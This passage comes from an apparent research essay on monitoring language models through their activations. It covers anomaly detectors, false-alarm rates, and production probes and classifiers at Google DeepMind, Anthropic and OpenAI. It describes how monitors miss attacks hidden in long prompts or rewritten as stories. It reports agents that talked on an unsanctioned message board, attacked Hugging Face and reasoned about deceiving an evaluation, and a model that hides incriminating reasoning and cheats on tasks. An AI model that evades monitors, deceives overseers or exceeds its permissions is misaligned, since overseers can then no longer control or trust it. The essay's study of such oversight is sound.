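The assumptions are not realistic for an assistant. An odd request about code is probably close to other requests about code and far from recipes, so adding a cluster of recipes to the trusted set should hardly affect the odd request's score. Real tasks also overlap, and some are far more common than others. The theorem therefore predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Morteza and Li also report results for real networks of a single design, averaged over six sets of outliers. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.932 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to 0.827 with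 the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. But the classifier's error rate also rose from 5% to 24%, so weaker representations may explain part of the drop.

### One Gaussian for every task

Morteza and Li's score at least uses the location of each cluster, whereas many detectors for language models treat all the clusters as one.

Suppose that, along one direction in the activations, normal inputs have a standard deviation of 1 within each task, and the centres of the tasks have a standard deviation of 3. The variance of the whole trusted set is then 1² + 3² = 10. An anomaly that moves an input 5 units from its task's centre moves it 5 standard deviations by that task's spread, but only 5/√10, or about 1.6, standard deviations under a single Gaussian fitted to the whole set. The anomaly can even make the input look more normal. If the task's centre is at −4 and the overall mean is 0, the anomaly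 can move the input from −4 to 1, which is closer to the overall mean.

The table shows how the result depends on the spread of the tasks, if their centres also follow a Gaussian.

| Standard deviation of task centres | Pooled standard deviation | Size of the anomaly in pooled units | AUROC | Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single task) | 1.0 | 5.0 | above 0.999 | 99.9% |
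| 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.99 | 94% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 35% |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 8% |

The anomaly is the same in every row. Only the variety of the normal work has changed.

This happens only if the anomaly moves the activations along a direction in which ordinary tasks also differ. If tasks don't differ along that direction, the pooled variance stays at 1 and the anomaly still counts as 5 standard deviations. So how much varied tasks hurt detection depends on how much anomalies overlap with normal differences between tasks. Nobody has measured this overlap for the anomalies people worry about most. There is some reason to expect it, because an assistant that writes fiction has to represent characters who lie. If it uses the same direction when it deceives a user, that direction already varies among its harmless inputs.

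Fitting each task separately restores the full 5 standard deviations only if the detector compares the input with the right task. A detector that picks the nearest cluster may match the anomaly to the wrong task. If many tasks lie along the direction in the example, a move of 5 units will often end near the centre of another task.

Separate fitting also needs trusted data for every task. A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has an inverse only if there are at least 4,097 examples, so 3,000 tasks would need more than 12 million, and people would have to be confident about the model's behaviour in every example. Giving each task its own mean but using one covariance matrix for all of them, as Lee and colleagues did for images, requires less data. Even then, if a rare task has only ten trusted examples, the error in its estimated mean raises the average D² of its new normal inputs by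 a tenth, from 4,096 to about 4,506. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs from a well-covered task would be about 4,246, so the detector would flag nearly every normal input from the rare one.

This error is predictable, and a developer who knew how many examples each task had could correct for it. The correction is impossible for a task with no examples, because there is no mean to correct. Even a few examples can help a great deal, as they did with Swahili for Feng and colleagues' detector.

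### Ten anomalies in ten million requests

False alarms matter so much because anomalies are presumably rare. If an assistant gets 10 million requests a day and ten are anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal requests will raise about 500,000 false alarms a day and 9.5 true ones. About one alarm in 53,000 is real. Reviewing every alarm for two minutes would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day.

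True and false alarms would be equally common if the false-alarm rate were 9.5 in 9,999,990, or just under one in a million. The variety of normal use makes such a low rate very hard to reach. A detector that flagged every message in Chatterji and colleagues' category of games and role play, and no other normal message, would still have a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 4,000 times too high.

The AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common anomalies are. It also averages the share of anomalies caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, so rates below one in a million add at most 0.000001 to the score. Two detectors can therefore have the same AUROC to five decimal places even if one catches every anomaly at a false-alarm rate of one in a million and the other catches none.

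If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two Gaussians of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.99, which would be among the better results in this field. At a threshold that flags one normal request in a million, the same detector catches only about 7% of anomalies, fewer than one of the ten each day. Catching 95% at that false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.999997.

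The more useful of two detectors can have the lower AUROC. A detector that scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and gives the other 10% random scores has an AUROC of only 0.95, but it can catch that 90% with no false alarms. Tests would be more informative for monitoring if they reported the share of anomalies caught at very low false-alarm rates.

But measuring such rates requires a lot of data. If a detector raises no alarms on 3 million normal inputs, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million, provided those inputs resemble the ones it will receive in use. If it raises none on 3,000 inputs, we can only be that confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, which could still mean up to 10,000 false alarms a day in the example.

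### Narrower definitions of normal

Different uses of an assistant can be monitored with separate detectors. Many businesses use a model for a single purpose, such as answering questions about bills or drafting sales emails, and a detector fitted to one such product has to handle far less variety. In the pooled example, reducing the standard deviation of the task centres from 3 to 1 raised the share of anomalies caught from 35% to 94%.

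Anthropic's data give this reply some support. In February 2026, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of traffic through its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, compared with 19% of conversations on its chat site. The API figure combines many customers' traffic, so a typical single product probably covers a much narrower range of tasks. The figure also includes Claude Code, which splits programming work into small calls that Anthropic counts under many different tasks.

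However, narrow products may not be the ones that most need monitoring. Anthropic rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how many decisions users left to the model. The rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and it was highest for work such as building apps, games and presentations, which can be done in many acceptable ways. An agent with that much freedom could do more damage than a billing assistant, and its normal behaviour is harder to define.

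A developer can still narrow what counts as normal for a general assistant by conditioning on the task, which means comparing each request only with trusted requests of the same kind. Both companies already use language models to sort conversations by topic or task without anyone reading them, so this labelling is practical at scale. The labels record only what a request is about, not whether the model handled it in the usual way. Obtaining trusted examples for each label is harder. Where a task has too few, the detector can fall back on a broader group, such as all translation, though behaviour will vary more within that group.

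The task label has to come from something the monitored model can't influence. If the detector infers the task from the same activations it is checking, an anomaly that changes those activations may also change the label, causing the detector to compare the input with the wrong group. It is safer to take the label from instructions a business gives the model in advance, or from a separate classifier that reads only the user's request. Conditioning on the task is also difficult when a long session moves from one task to another.

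### Second checks and batches

If a second check follows, as Keenan and colleagues suggest, the first detector doesn't have to be accurate enough to act on alone. In the example with 10 million requests, suppose the second check catches 95% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal requests that reach it. About 500 false alarms would remain, along with nine of the ten anomalies. A small team could read them all in a day or two.

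The calculation assumes that the second check is still right 99.9% of the time on requests the first detector flagged. If both tend to flag unfamiliar work, they will make many of the same mistakes, so a developer should test the second check on normal requests that the first flagged. Combining two methods that use the same activations may not help much, as with autoencoder features and the Mahalanobis distance on the quirky Llama models.

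Compute also limits how many requests the second check can examine. Even with 250 parameter changes instead of the usual 1,000, using functional attribution on 5% of requests would add an average of 12.5 model runs per request. To keep that average to a tenth of a run, the first detector could pass on only one request in 2,500. At that threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would miss about half of the anomalies. A second check that needs less compute, such as a language model that reads the conversation, allows a lower threshold but may miss anomalies that leave the text looking ordinary.

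Reviewing requests in batches after the model has answered them can save reviewers a lot of effort. False alarms caused by variety often have a common source, so reviewers can group them and read a few from each group. For example, they could dismiss thousands of tax questions flagged in April within minutes, then add some of them to the trusted set. But dismissing a whole group is risky if an anomaly can end up in an otherwise harmless one.

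Scoring steps in batches also helps with long sessions. If an anomaly raises the score of each step by one standard deviation, no single step looks suspicious. If the ordinary variation is independent between steps, the same rise averaged over 50 steps is about seven standard deviations, which would be enough to catch about 99% of such sessions at a false-alarm rate of one in a million. In practice, an unfamiliar but harmless task would probably raise the scores of all its steps together, and averaging would not remove that.

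Comparing requests across a whole day works best for anomalies that recur. Fake positives were common enough for this in Roger and colleagues' diamond programs, but ten anomalous requests in 10 million would not be. If the normal requests form a single Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, a standard result on large random matrices implies that a cluster of anomalies 5 standard deviations away stands out as a direction of unusually high variation only once it contains about 8,000 of the 10 million requests. Real traffic also contains thousands of harmless clusters, many of them with more than 8,000 requests.

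## What developers report from frontier models in use

Outsiders can rarely read the activations of closed frontier models or see their traffic, so most public knowledge about monitoring them comes from developers' papers and from system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described monitors that use activations. Almost all of these are supervised probes for known kinds of misuse.

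### Probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini

The most detailed account is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes convert the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, a list of numbers for each token, into a single score for the prompt.

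The training data included attack requests labelled by security experts, ordinary user requests, and "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks (such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened). Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. When they set the threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

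Developers trained most of the probes for detecting attacks on Gemini on short prompts only, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The simplest probe, which scores each token and averages the scores, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts.

For example, suppose the probe flags a prompt when the average token score is above 0, each token of a harmful request scores 5, and each harmless token scores −1. If 100 tokens of harmless code follow a 100-token harmful request, the average is 2 and the probe flags the prompt. If 899,900 tokens of harmless code follow the same request, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag it.

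Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because every extra token is another chance of one. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within each sliding window of ten tokens, then takes the highest. The table compares it with four other probes. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token.

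| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest token scores | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Sliding window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

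Training on long prompts worked too, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although its training data included such conversations. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. When Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify those requests itself, it missed 21%.

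The short test prompts without attacks were coding requests, including real traffic from a different Google product than the one that supplied the training data. The 0.7% false-alarm rate is therefore fairly realistic, though at 10 million requests a day it would still mean 70,000 false alarms. The long prompts are more artificial because Kramár and colleagues made them by adding whole code repositories to real requests.

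A probe with these error rates is more useful for initial screening than for final decisions. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. The paper's error rates come from test sets, not from that deployment.

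### Activation classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began with separate models that read the text of a conversation. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these models raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 extra refusals. They also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the monitored model. A probe avoids most of this extra compute because it uses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

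In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. When they set each system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the probe was almost as robust to attacks as separate text classifiers. They set that rate on public data, so it doesn't show how often the probe would interrupt Anthropic's own users.

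They also found that errors are more independent between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, which makes a probe and a text classifier a good pair for two-stage monitoring.

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, and kept them for its next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the classifiers monitor activations while the model is writing. If the activations suggest that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the reply and a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, so even with supervised probes it reuses the method but not the fitted detector.

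The card's performance figures for misuse monitoring cover the whole multi-stage system, so they don't show how often the activation classifiers alone raise a false alarm. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards as a whole blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but also hindered some legitimate use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the new safeguards might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, or agents that run for a long time.

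### The search for unusual behaviour

These classifiers look for misuse by people. OpenAI uses a separate "misalignment monitor" to detect abnormal behavior by the model itself. It reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). As the Astra card describes it, this monitor works on text rather than activations.

OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Anomaly detectors that read activations are one candidate.

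Anthropic has come closer to using an anomaly detector. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that flagged training transcripts in which sparse autoencoder features reached the 99th percentile of their activation. The pipeline found episodes of strategic manipulation, bypassing security and breaking rules. In one example, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

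This method resembles an anomaly detector because a percentile threshold needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour, but people still have to choose which features to monitor. If the percentiles come from ordinary transcripts, a 99th-percentile threshold on one feature flags 1% of those transcripts. With 100 independent features, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The method is therefore better suited to choosing transcripts for people to read than to raising alarms, and it may miss misbehaviour that involves none of the monitored features.

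Anthropic has used related methods to investigate models before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, and attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence each other. An earlier card describes how Anthropic used "feature activation monitoring" to follow up cases in which a model had deceived someone by leaving out information. These studies examined particular behaviours and did not monitor all traffic.

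| Monitor | Model | Input to the monitor | What it looks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | activations | requests for help with cyberattacks | supervised probe |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | activations | harmful exchanges | supervised probe |
| OpenAI, activation classifiers | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | activations | known kinds of harmful content | supervised probe |
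| Anthropic, as *White-Box Interpretability* describes it | Claude Mythos Preview | activations | unusually strong features | between the two kinds |
| OpenAI, misalignment monitor | GPT-6 Astra | reasoning, actions and conversation | unauthorised behaviour | text monitor |

There is no test of a detector fitted only to normal activations in the main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper, the overview and safeguards sections of the Astra card, *Path to Astra*, or OpenAI's account of how it detected and investigated the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. These documents don't cover some other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and a developer could use such a detector without publishing anything about it. The nearest precedent from a frontier developer is the outlier detector that Bai and colleagues tested in 2022.

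### Why successful probes are weak evidence

The probes show that a frontier model's activations differ enough between harmful and harmless requests for a small classifier to tell them apart. An anomaly detector also needs such a difference, but without labels it may still fail to find it. On all six open models in Chen and colleagues' study, the Mahalanobis score did worse than a supervised probe.

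A probe can also learn from labels not to flag unusual but harmless inputs. A question about the Equifax breach is rare in ordinary traffic and shares its subject with real attacks, but the Gemini probes learned from labelled examples to treat such questions as harmless. The selected probe still wrongly flagged 6.7% of the hard negatives in its test. A developer could add such questions to an anomaly detector's trusted set, but that might also make real attacks look more normal.

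The probes' failures are more informative about anomaly detectors than their successes are. Like the probes, a Mahalanobis detector would have to either average over a long prompt or score its most unusual token. A detector fitted to short prompts might also flag harmless prompts because they are long, much as Feng and colleagues' detector flagged harmless conversations in Swahili. The tests on quirky models used short questions, so they don't show how detectors handle long prompts.

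### An anomaly that nobody implanted

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had implanted the behaviour, and two reports describe it in detail, so it is a rare chance to see how a real anomaly in a frontier model is discovered.

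In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who took part from Redwood Research, studied the incident for METR, which evaluates frontier models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

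According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board, and disallowed internet access, around May 26. The alerts that followed came from ordinary security and system monitoring. On June 27, a security tool reported unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A second alert followed on July 5, after heavy agent activity made a shared software service unavailable. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion, OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. Another alert on July 19, about unusual calls to internal services, led to the investigation that connected the two events a day later.

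OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It does not mention examining activations in its accounts of the detection or this review. Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Public knowledge of the models' motives therefore comes from what the agents wrote.

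OpenAI believes that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report as part of their investigation. OpenAI is also adding sensors to detect anomalies in its computing workloads, but these monitor the machines rather than the models' activations.

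In this incident, the models' reasoning was very explicit about trying to deceive the evaluation, so a reader of the transcripts could see that something was wrong. The incident is therefore not a good test of the case that most motivates mechanistic anomaly detection, in which the output looks ordinary.

A trusted set can be hard to collect. OpenAI, for example, found that cheating on tasks and probing the surrounding computer systems had both become more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. A trusted set taken from those runs would have contained such behaviour, and a detector might have learned to accept it.

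The case would have suited an anomaly detector in another way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were between 1% and 6% of the total. An offline detector is much more likely to catch a recurring anomaly this common than ten unusual requests in ten million.

OpenAI could still test this. It kept copies of the research model in restricted storage and has the transcripts, so it could run them through the model and record the activations. It could then fit a detector to ordinary evaluation runs and check whether the agents' scores rose before the first security alert. The results would be more relevant to frontier models than another experiment with an implanted backdoor, but only OpenAI or someone with its permission could run the test.

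### Unknown misses and selective disclosure

Unlike benchmarks, monitoring a model in use covers the real mix of requests and includes anomalies that nobody designed. Reviewers can read the flagged cases and count how many are real anomalies, but the miss rate stays unknown because they can't count the anomalies that no monitor flagged.

Results from two monitors can be combined to estimate roughly how many anomalies both missed. Suppose one finds 40 real anomalies, the other finds 30, and 12 are in both sets. The second monitor has caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the monitors work independently, the second one's 30 cases are also about 30% of the total, which suggests 100 anomalies, of which both monitors missed 42. If the monitors tend to catch the same cases, the true total is higher. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought would probably miss many of the same cases.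 A text monitor paired with an activation monitor should give a better estimate, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of such a pair were more independent.

Deciding which alarms are real is also hard at this scale. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the related concern that most of the models that judged Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's evaluations came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

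Developers also control what outsiders see. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues would investigate, could remove non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. They write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. But they also acknowledge that not wanting to deter companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

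*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The problem would be worse for activation monitors, because readers can judge quoted reasoning for themselves but would need access to the model and the trusted set to check an activation score.
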